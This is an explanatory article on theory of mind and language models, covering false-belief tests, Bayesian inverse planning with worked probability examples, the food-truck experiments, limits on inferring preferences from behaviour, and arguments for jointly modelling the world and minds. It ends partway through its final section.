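# Joint reasoning about actions, mental states and the world in language models, and what would make it interpretable and safe to deploy

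## Actions, mental states and the world: the terms and where the question comes from

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The name comes from research on chimpanzees in the 1970s. Developmental psychologists adopted the term in studying children, and since about 2022 computer scientists have asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have this capacity too. Much of this research uses small domestic scenes in which someone misses something that happens.

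Ann leaves her mug on the kitchen table and goes out of the room. While she is away, Ben moves the mug to the cabinet and shuts the door. Ann comes back wanting tea.

The mug is in the cabinet, Ann believes it is on the table, and she will probably walk to the table. Neither the mug's location nor Ann's belief is enough on its own to predict where she will go. Someone who knew only the location would expect her to go to the cabinet. Knowing only her belief would give no reason to expect her to go anywhere, because she might not want the mug.

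| Change to the scene | Where the mug is | Where Ann thinks it is | What Ann wants | Her likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cabinet | Table | Tea | Goes to the table |
| Ben leaves the mug alone | Table | Table | Tea | Goes to the table |
| Ann watches Ben from the hall | Cabinet | Cabinet | Tea | Opens the cabinet |
| Ann has come back for her keys | Cabinet | Table | Her keys | Looks for the keys |
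| The cabinet has a glass door | Cabinet | Table, until she looks up | Tea | Opens the cabinet, if she looks up |

Ann takes the same step whether or not Ben moves the mug, so she cannot be acting on the mug's real location. The world still matters because it determines what she can see, which is why a glass door changes the prediction. It also determines what happens once she acts. An observer who lost track of where the mug really is could not predict that she will find the table empty, change her belief and start to search.

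### The terms

The world state is how things are in the scene, whether or not anyone in it knows. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal vocabulary for software that reasons about agents. It defines the world state similarly, as a situation that holds regardless of any agent, and treats it as what mental states are about. An observation is the part of the scene that a given agent can see, hear or otherwise learn. Ann observed the mug on the table but did not observe Ben moving it.

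A belief is what an agent takes to be true of the world. A false belief differs from the world state. Ann's belief is false, even though her observations support it. A desire is something an agent wants to be the case, and a goal is a desire the agent is now acting on. An action is something an agent does in pursuit of a goal. This definition follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which treats action as activity directed at an end. If Ben's elbow knocks the mug off the table, the world state changes, but Ben has not acted in this sense. Beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings are mental states, which an observer cannot see directly.

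An intention, unlike a desire, settles what to do. Ann may want to make tea and also want to phone her sister, yet do neither for an hour. Once she intends to make tea, she has decided. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed this distinction in the 1980s and treats intentions as elements of partial plans (Bratman, 1987). Ann's intention commits her to using a kettle and a mug but leaves the choice of teabag for later. In the resulting belief-desire-intention account, as Zuppiroli and colleagues summarise it, beliefs supply the information and desires the motivation, deliberation turns the two into an intention, and the intention directly causes the action. Computer scientists later built software agents based on this account. An observer can predict several steps from an intention, but might predict none from a passing desire.

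Mental states can also be about other mental states. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), defines the "order" of a question as the number of mental states one must attribute to answer it. "Where will Ann look for the mug?" is first-order, and "Where does Ben think Ann will look?" is second-order. The answers can differ. If Ann watched from the hall and Ben never noticed her, Ann has a true belief about the mug, but Ben has a false belief about Ann. Some tests for language models go up to the fourth order, about the level at which Premack and Woodruff (1978) thought people begin to feel uncomfortable.

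### From chimpanzees to children

David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind", which an individual has if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because the system of inferences can be used to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to get bananas he couldn't reach. Then they stopped the tape and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which a box loaded with cement blocks stood in the way.

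Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood that the actor wanted the bananas and assumed he knew how to get them. They admitted that the experiment alone could not exclude rival explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the piece that completed it, or she might have picked what she would do in the actor's place. They noted that the second explanation still accepts part of their interpretation, because Sarah would be attributing a purpose to the actor, though not knowledge.

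Another gap in the experiment, more important for later work, is that the actor was not mistaken about anything. When an agent's beliefs are true, an observer can predict the agent's next step from the goal and the world state without considering beliefs. Bloom and German (2000) credit the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others, with seeing this in 1978. Someone who knows there is chocolate in the basket and sees another person looking for food may expect her to try the basket simply because the chocolate is there. A test of whether an observer takes beliefs into account therefore needs an agent whose belief is false.

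Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green box. The child is asked where Maxi will look for his chocolate when he comes back. This is the false-belief test, and Ann's mug is a version of it. In the best-known variant, the Sally-Anne test of 1985, Anne moves the object and Sally is mistaken about where it is. A second form, the unexpected-contents test, replaces the move with a misleading container, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The child has to say what somebody who has read only the label will think is inside.

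Younger children consistently name the place where the object really is, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so they are answering from the world state rather than guessing. They typically switch to the right answer in the preschool years. This happens in every country psychologists have studied, though somewhat earlier in some than in others. Researchers still disagree about whether infants already grasp false belief in some form. Apes appear to understand what others want and whether others know something, but they most likely don't understand that others can believe something untrue.

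Passing the test is weaker evidence that a child understands false beliefs than it seems. With two boxes, a child who thinks only "Maxi didn't see, so he'll get it wrong" has just one wrong box to choose, and that box is the correct answer. *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that when researchers added a third box, they found that children did not reliably understand false beliefs until six or seven. If a four-year-old can pass the test without reasoning about Maxi's belief, a computer program could in principle do the same.

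### What a language model learns from

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The network learns these probabilities from enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that human raters prefer, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Developers do not program in a concept of belief. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For example, it might write that Ann left before Ben moved the mug, so she did not see the move, so she still thinks the mug is on the table. Reasoning models get extra training to produce such steps, which improves their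 performance on many logical problems. The written steps may not be what produced the answer.

Text is an odd place to learn about minds, because people seldom write down what everybody knows and they favour what is interesting. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named the resulting mismatch between the world and its description "reporting bias". For their 2013 paper, *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, they ran a program that collects general facts from text. It extracted the fact that a person may have eyes nearly a million times, but the fact that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. In a sample of about a trillion words from the web, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed".

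They thought some knowledge is rarely stated because people learn it before they can talk, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, that you can see nearby things when nothing blocks them, and that people act for reasons. A novelist who has Ann walk to the table won't usually add that she believed the mug was there, or that she couldn't see through the cabinet door. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind*, add that most text follows one main character and describes that person's thoughts but only mentions the other characters. Text also doesn't show which words somebody considered and rejected, or why. If you ask where Taylor lives and get the answer "somewhere in the U.S.", you infer from the missing detail that the speaker doesn't know or would rather not say.

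It is less clear how much this holds models back. Gordon and Van Durme themselves pointed out that writers reveal their unstated expectations when those expectations fail. For example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "she looked on the table, but the mug had gone" would imply that she believed the mug was there. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reviews research which found that language models recover some of what writers leave out, but still reflect the slant of their training text.

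Reporting bias also affects the tests. A short story mentions few things, and those tend to matter, so the wording alone can point to the answer. Kim and colleagues (2023) call the result "illusory" theory of mind in *FANToM*, a test built from conversations partly for this reason. General knowledge about the world can also give an answer away. In an example from *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually kept there.

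### The argument of 2022 to 2024

In the first prominent assessment, in October 2022, Sap and colleagues reported that GPT-3, then one of the largest models, fell well short of people on questions about beliefs and social situations, and they doubted that size alone would close the gap. In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that newer models passed false-belief tests about as well as young children, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them unplanned. Within the month, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) changed a story about a mislabelled bag of popcorn by making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person reading the label would believe it. Over the next year and a half, more researchers joined each side. Some found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false beliefs,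 hints and irony; others found that small changes to a story broke the performance, and suspected that models relied on memorised tests or shallow cues. One group tried altered stories on people, who also did worse on them, though not as badly as the models. Hu and colleagues later argued that the two sides had been asking different questions. The optimists mostly tested whether a model gives the same answers as people, while the sceptics wanted to know whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation.

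Keller and Eisenmann describe later work by Pi and colleagues, who examined the models' errors on Ullman's altered stories and traced many of them to physical reasoning. The models failed to infer that a person standing in front of a transparent bag sees what is inside. When the researchers stated this in the story, many of the errors went away. The test of beliefs was therefore partly a test of physical knowledge. This complicates attempts to measure theory of mind in isolation, but it is what one would expect if predicting Ann's actions requires reasoning about the cabinet door as well as her beliefs.

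*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) finds that more recent models match people at modelling what others know. According to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), the open issue with the classic test is how models solve it. That leaves three questions.

Joint reasoning means estimating the world state, the mental states and the action together, so that evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. Suppose Ann walks straight to the cabinet, perhaps because she saw Ben move the mug or because she wants the sugar. An observer who learns that she never takes sugar should become more confident that she saw him move the mug. Inferring the beliefs and goals behind an action in this way is called inverse planning. It is unclear whether joint reasoning is needed, since separate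 shortcuts might do nearly as well, or might fail as soon as somebody changes the door.

Do language models reason this way, by themselves or with added structure? A correct answer about Ann's belief is weak evidence that a model does if it then predicts that she will go to the cabinet.

Can developers make such reasoning inspectable, so that someone can see which belief a system has attributed to a person and correct it? Can they also make it safe enough to use with real people, whose beliefs are not written down in a story?

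## Inferring beliefs and goals together from what someone does

Ann walks to the cabinet, and an observer wants to know why. The observer can first predict what she would do if she held a certain belief and had a certain goal, which is forward prediction. Inverse planning repeats this for every belief and goal Ann might have, then favours the combinations that made her actual step likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this as a model of how people understand each other's actions in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes it as a standard cognitive model of theory of mind. When the observer weighs the combinations by the rules of probability, researchers call the approach Bayesian theory of mind.

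### From the world to an action

The kitchen is in some state. What Ann observes of it depends on where she stands and what blocks her view. She forms a belief from that observation and what she thought before. Then she usually picks the action that looks best given her belief and her goal.

A belief in this framework is a set of probabilities. Ann might give a probability of 0.8 to the mug being on the table and 0.2 to it being in the cabinet. She scores each action by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. If finding the mug has a value of 10 to her and crossing the room has a value of −1, going to the table has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and going to the cabinet has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.

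An Ann who always did the best thing would go to the table every time. Real people are less reliable, so modellers make better actions more probable instead of certain. The usual formula, softmax or Boltzmann choice, is:

P(a | b, g) = exp(β × Q(a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(a′))

P(a | b, g) is the probability that Ann takes action a, given her belief b and goal g. Q(a) is the expected utility of that action under the same belief and goal, and the sum runs over all her possible actions a′. The number β sets how reliably she picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very large β she almost never errs. At β = 0.37 she goes to the table about nine times in ten. She is less likely to make a mistake the more expected utility it would lose.

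An observer who models Ann's choices with softmax need not assume that she makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how economists derived the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but have passing preferences that nobody else can see. If those preferences follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choices an outside observer sees follow softmax exactly. Machine learning researchers arrived at the formula by rewarding their programs for keeping some randomness in their actions.

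Most behaviour takes more than one step, and sometimes the best first step is to find something out. Modellers represent such behaviour with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is a decision process because the agent makes a series of choices that change its situation. It is Markov because what happens next depends only on the present state and action. It is partially observable because the agent can't see the whole state. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, list a POMDP's six parts: the possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the possible observations, the probability of each observation, and the reward for each action in each state.

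Their example is a game with two doors. One hides a reward of 10 and the other a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The player can open a door or, for a penalty of 1, listen for a growl, but hears it from the wrong side 15% of the time. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. After one growl from the left, the player's belief in "left" rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.97 and the value of opening the right-hand door to about 6.7. Solving a POMDP means finding the best action for every belief the agent could come to hold.

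### From an action to a mind

The observer reverses all this with Bayes' rule:

P(b, g, w | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) × P(b | w) × P(g) × P(w)

The observer wants to know the probability on the left, that Ann has belief b and goal g and the world is in state w, given that she took action a. P(w) and P(g) are the probabilities the observer gave to that world state and that goal before Ann acted. P(b | w) is the probability that she would hold belief b if the world were in state w, which depends on her line of sight. P(a | b, g) is the forward prediction. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the four probabilities for each combination of b, g and w, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

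P(a | b, g) does not contain w, so Ann's choice depends on the world only through her beliefs. This is why she goes to the empty table when she hasn't seen Ben's move. The formula also treats her goal as independent of the world, which is a simplification, since an open biscuit tin can make people want a biscuit.

Suppose the observer watched Ben put the mug in the cabinet, so w is known, but has no idea whether Ann saw him. The observer gives equal probability to Ann believing the mug is in the cabinet and believing it is on the table. She wants tea with probability 0.7 and water with probability 0.3. She needs the mug for tea and a glass for water, and everyone knows the glasses are in the cabinet. With probability 0.9, she goes where she thinks the item she needs is. The observer then sees her walk to the cabinet.

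| What Ann wants | Where she thinks the mug is | Probability before she moves | Chance she would walk to the cabinet | Product | Joint estimate afterwards | Estimate from separate figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Cabinet | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Tea | Table | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Water | Cabinet | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Water | Table | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

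The products add up to 0.62, and dividing each by that sum gives the joint estimate. In this estimate, Ann wants tea with probability 0.56 and thinks the mug is in the cabinet with probability 0.73. Both figures are correct, but an observer who keeps only these two and later multiplies them to recover the combinations gets the last column. There, the probability that Ann wants tea and thinks the mug is on the table is 0.15, almost three times the joint estimate. The joint estimate is lower because, if she had wanted tea and thought the mug was on the table, she would most likely have gone there.

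The error matters once the observer learns more. If Ann says she is making tea, the probability that she thinks the mug is in the cabinet should rise to 0.9. If she says she wants water, it should fall back to 0.5, where it was before she moved, because she would have gone to the cabinet for a glass whatever she thought about the mug. If the observer keeps separate probabilities for her goal and her belief, it stays at 0.73 in both cases. Her goal and belief were independent before she moved, but observing the move makes them dependent because both help explain it.

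### The food-truck experiments

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) tested whether people make inferences of this kind. Participants watched short animations of a student leaving his office for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. In a typical animation, the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the animation.

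Seventeen people at MIT took part, and the researchers excluded one who misunderstood the instructions. The 78 animations differed in the starting point, the path, the buildings and whether a second truck was there. After each one, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck and what he thought, before setting off, was in the hidden spot. A program calculated the same ratings by solving a POMDP for every set of desires on a grid and applying Bayes' rule to beliefs and desires together. The analysis used only the 54 animations that ran to the end, because participants found the ones that stopped halfway confusing. The program's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs.

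Its worse performance on beliefs fits what psychologists know about children, who understand goals long before they understand false beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that a person's movement often directly shows what they want. For example, reaching for a glass suggests that a person wants it, but doesn't show what she thinks is in it.

They removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered. In one version the student knew where every truck was, and in another he never changed his beliefs after looking. Both versions did much worse, even on desires. An observer who can't represent the student's false hope about the Mexican truck can't explain his detour well, and so misjudges what he likes.

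The first experiment in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) has the same 78 scenarios and the same profile of seventeen participants as the 2011 experiment, so it looks like a fuller analysis of the same data and probably shouldn't count as a replication. The paper excludes five scenarios in which the student took a detour that no belief or desire could justify. On the other 73, the correlations were 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The paper also adds a rival model without mental states, which predicted ratings from movement alone, such as how far the student had moved towards each truck.

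This alternative, based on movement cues, did about as well on beliefs, at 0.77. It had ten weights fitted to the data, and its predictions fell mostly into two clumps, but its result still means that belief ratings alone don't show that people reason about minds. The desire ratings are stronger evidence, because the movement cues reached only 0.62 on them. But the scenarios fall into seven types, and within a type the program's predictions for desires had almost no relation to people's ratings. The program had captured only the differences between checking the hidden spot and not checking, or between staying and turning back.

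People might make what Baker and colleagues call a joint inference in steps, by settling on a likely desire, using it to work out the belief, and then adjusting the desire. Baker and colleagues do not mean that people evaluate every combination at once, as the program did.

### What an action says about the world

So far the observer has known where the mug is. Suppose instead that the observer has just arrived and thinks the mug is equally likely to be in either place. Ann has been in the kitchen, and is right about the mug with probability 0.8. The observer still thinks she is equally likely to believe it is in either place, so the figures in the table still hold. But when she walks to the cabinet, the probability that the mug is there also rises, from 0.5 to 0.64. If the observer hears that she wants tea, it rises to 0.74. If the observer hears that she wants water instead, it returns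 to 0.5. If Ann knew no more about the mug than the observer did, her walk would leave the probability at 0.5, whatever she wanted.

The second experiment in the 2017 paper asked people for this kind of inference. Three food carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, stood in the north, west and east spots, but participants couldn't see which was where. They saw only the path of a man who preferred Afghani to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and who kept looking until he found the best open cart. The Afghani and Burmese carts could each be closed, so there were 24 possible worlds, from six arrangements of the carts times four combinations of open and closed.

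In one scenario the man sees the north cart, walks on to the west, then returns to the north and eats there. He can't have found an open Afghani cart in the north, or he would have stayed. If the west cart had been Colombian, he would have gone on to look for the Afghani one in the east. So the Afghani cart must be in the west but closed, and he has gone back for Burmese. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement. Across 19 paths and 176 people recruited online, the program's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91.

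| What the program assumes | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 | Hidden carts, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent knows where everything is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| The agent never updates a belief | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| Walking costs nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues, no mental states | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

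The last column is the best evidence that people reason this way. These participants answered questions only about carts, not about mental states, yet the programs that left out uncertain beliefs or the effort of walking did badly. Predictions based on movement cues also did badly, even with 48 fitted weights. The researchers had not designed the model for this task.

All these figures measure agreement between a program and people, so a program that made the same mistakes as people would score very well. The figures cannot show that either was right about the student, which was a triangle on a screen with no desires.

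### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

In an example from the 2011 paper, Harold crosses campus on a Sunday morning and finds the library locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he tried anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may have known it was closed and come to use the drop box. A weak belief with a strong desire can produce the same walk as a strong belief with a weak desire, so the observer needs other evidence, such as the time of day, to choose between them.

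The economics paper *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that an observer can infer both an agent's rewards and the hidden workings of its environment from its behaviour. The observer must already know the number of possible states, how heavily the agent discounts the future, the distribution of the random part of its choices, its rewards for one reference action, and its initial belief. But someone watching Ann is usually trying to infer her initial belief.

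The difficulty gets much worse if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π is what she does in every situation. The observer knows π and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. They already assume the observer knows her complete policy and her surroundings, so watching her for longer would not help.

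Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and find that it favours absurd explanations. Ann might want nothing and just carry out her policy, she might want to do exactly what she does in each situation, or she might hate what she does and always choose the worst option. Each of these takes little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to include anyway. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible explanation also gives the same behaviour, from a program of about the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Ann likes tea and is good at getting it or loathes tea and is consistently terrible at avoiding it.

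The theorem assumes a programming language in which operations such as "take the opposite" are short, as they are in ordinary languages. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because human bias involves so much detail. The point about the mirror image doesn't depend on this conjecture.

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how sensibly people act, and that these assumptions can't have come from observation alone. The usual reply to the theorem is to build in such assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) consider two in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. One is that people act close to optimally, which rules out the tea-loathing Ann. The other is that the observer already knows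 what someone wants in certain tasks, and can use those to learn how she tends to act before turning to other tasks.

The conclusions are only as good as the assumptions. In the kitchen example, the chance that a tea-drinking Ann thinks the mug is in the cabinet was 0.9 because the observer had assumed that she goes to the right place with probability 0.9. Had the observer assumed 0.6, the answer would have been 0.6. If Ann always tries the cabinet first, her walk is no evidence of what she believes, and the answer stays at 0.5.

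In a more familiar example from Shah and colleagues, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes only random error can't tell whether she underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. To tell, the observer needs to know that people tend to underestimate how long things take. Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn such biases from the behaviour of simulated people. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned so much less accurately than an exact method that the loss outweighed the gain.

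*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses mathematically how wrong the assumptions can be before they do harm. Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine learning term for inferring rewards from behaviour. The paper shows that inference based on the softmax assumption still works despite many kinds of error, whereas inference that assumes perfect choice works despite none. That is a good reason to prefer softmax. But Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the damage in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and found that a very mild error about how someone chooses can lead to a very large error about what she wants.

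In one simulation in *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person who can't see more than four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. An observer who assumes softmax choice infers that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of a person harmed reward inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. Some irrational behaviour even made rewards easier to infer, provided the observer knew which kind of irrationality it was.

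A person's uncertainty can also help an observer infer what she wants. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% but leaves it at home when the chance is 20% reveals roughly how much she minds getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that with a wide enough range of such decisions, an observer can determine this trade-off to any level of precision. However, the method infers only desires, because the observer has to know already what the person believed at each decision.

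Baker and colleagues think the assumption that people act almost rationally may be about right for walking to food, which people and their ancestors have done for a very long time. They add that people may also apply this assumption in situations where others don't plan well, and so overestimate how rational others are. If so, a system that copied human judgments faithfully would make the same mistake.

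Inverse planning can only choose among the beliefs, goals and costs that someone has listed. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write part of that list. If Alice and Bob share several dishes at dinner, a standard model concludes that each of them wanted to taste several dishes. It can't infer from the sharing that they are close unless closeness is among its hypotheses, so *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* added relationships to the hypotheses.

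### Beliefs about beliefs

The student in the food-truck experiments thought only about trucks, not about anyone else's thoughts, which kept the calculation small. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one person has to reason about another's thinking. Zoe wants to run into Ali, who picks a bar that is good and close to his work, so she has to predict his choice before making her own. If she meets him, she can infer roughly where he works and use that to find him the next evening. A single Bayesian network, the usual diagram of causes with a fixed set of nodes, can express what Zoe thinks but not her reasoning about someone else's reasoning.

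General probabilistic programs can infer beliefs and goals together, but they are easy to get wrong. In one natural-looking program, Zoe chooses her bar by looking up where Ali is, which she has no way of knowing, so the program wrongly computes that they are almost certain to meet. Chandra and colleagues use a programming language called memo, which tracks what each person knows and won't run such a model.

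Even a correct formulation of the problem can take a lot of computation to solve. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extend the POMDP so that the state includes both the physical scene and the other agent's possible beliefs. In their two-player tiger game, both players listen. One hears a growl from the left and now thinks, with probability 0.85, that the tiger is there. She must also consider what the other player heard, because if he opens a door, the tiger may move and what she has heard will no longer help her locate it. With probability 0.745 he also heard a growl from the left and agrees with her. Otherwise he thinks the tiger is more likely on the right. After another round of listening he could hold any of three beliefs, and the number keeps growing with each round.

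That is one level of nesting. If she also considers what he thinks she thinks, she has to solve his problem, which contains a version of hers. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that with M candidate models of the other player at each of l levels, the number of POMDPs to solve grows as M to the power l. With ten candidates, that is ten problems at one level and a thousand at three. Even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of steps, so in practice the time needed can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. At two or more levels, even storing the beliefs becomes a problem. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) shows that a belief about beliefs about beliefs may need an unlimited number of parameters, and that no computable version of it can assign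 a probability to every case.

Much of the computation comes from handling hidden information. When all players can see everything, as in chess, *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) shows that the number of problems grows only in proportion to the number of levels. This doesn't help with Ann's mug, because nobody can have a false belief about a scene that everyone sees in full. When some things are hidden, *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) gets a similar reduction by using an old approximation in which agents plan as though all their uncertainty will vanish after the next step. Such an agent would never walk to a window just to look through it. People often do things like that, and an observer who assumes they don't will misread them.

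People can reason about nested beliefs, at least up to a point. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) examines how this is possible, using a model based on logic instead of probability. It proves that the reasoning remains intractable under most combinations of restrictions on the situation and becomes tractable under one. If people's reasoning resembles either kind of model, they must be solving easier versions of the problem, with few agents, few possibilities and few levels of nesting.

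## The argument that social reasoning needs one model of world and minds

If inference over nested beliefs so quickly becomes intractable, perhaps social reasoning can do without most of it. Many researchers think it needs at least a joint model, whose state covers both the physical scene and the minds in it, and which predicts how the two change together. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

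1. People act on the world as they take it to be.
2. The same scene can therefore lead to different actions, depending on whether Ann saw Ben move the mug.
3. The same beliefs and goals can also lead to different actions in different physical circumstances, such as when the cabinet has a glass door.
4. Actions change both things and minds. Ann's walk to the empty table moves her across the room and corrects her belief.

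An observer who keeps track of only the scene, or only the minds, must therefore sometimes predict wrongly.

### The proof

Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, give a formal version of this argument. Their opening example is also a mug that ends up in a cabinet while its owner looks away. Let w be the world state, m the mental states of the people in the scene, and P(a | w, m) the true probability that a person takes action a. A predictor that receives only w is insufficient whenever there are two mental states, m and m′, for which

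P(a | w, m) ≠ P(a | w, m′).

A predictor that receives only m is insufficient whenever there are two world states, w and w′, for which

P(a | w, m) ≠ P(a | w′, m).

A predictor that receives only w gets the same input whether the mental state is m or m′, so it must give the same probabilities in both cases. The true probabilities differ, so it is wrong in at least one case. The proof for a predictor that receives only m is the same, with w and m swapped.

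The half about the world seems to conflict with the inverse planning formula, in which Ann's choice depends on the world only through her beliefs, but the two use her beliefs at different times. In Fei and Zhao's framework, a person starts each step with some mental state, observes part of the scene, and then acts on that observation. So m is what Ann believes as she comes through the door, and w determines what she is about to see. If m already included everything she had just seen, knowing w would help predict whether she succeeds, but not what she tries to do.

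The proof doesn't show how often a one-sided predictor fails. Suppose Ben has moved a mug to the cabinet, and Ann, who wants tea, goes where she thinks the mug is nine times in ten. If she sees the move half the time, an observer who knows only where the mug is will predict her choice correctly 50% of the time, against 90% for one who also knows what she believes. If she sees the move 95% of the time, the first observer can always guess "cabinet" and be right 86% of the time. That is close to 90%, but when Ann hasn't seen the move, the guess is right only one time in ten.

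Predicting more than one step ahead also requires the transition, the step by which an action turns the present physical and mental state into the next one. Fei and Zhao divide an action into a physical movement, which includes speech, and its meaning, such as reassuring or deceiving someone. With w₁ and m₁ for the present and w₂ and m₂ for the next moment, they write:

P(w₂, m₂ | w₁, m₁, a) = P(w₂ | w₁, m₁, movement) × P(m₂ | w₁, m₁, movement, meaning)

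The next physical state depends on people's mental states because people react to each other, as when Ben notices Ann searching for a mug and fetches it. That state doesn't depend directly on what an action means, because wanting to comfort someone has no physical effect until you speak or reach out. The next mental state depends on the current physical state, current mental states, the physical action and its meaning. Handing someone a cup could be an apology or a trick, and how they take it depends on what they already think of you.

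Multiplying the two probabilities treats the physical and mental outcomes as independent once the present is known, which isn't quite right. For example, Ann might drop the mug, and whether she then thinks it is broken depends on whether it breaks. In this scheme, her belief can reflect the break only at the next step, when she observes the pieces.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns what information a predictor has, not how it stores it. A language model reading a story gets more than the present scene. It reads that Ann left, Ben moved the mug and Ann came back. A program could in principle predict "table" directly from these events, without representing Ann's belief.

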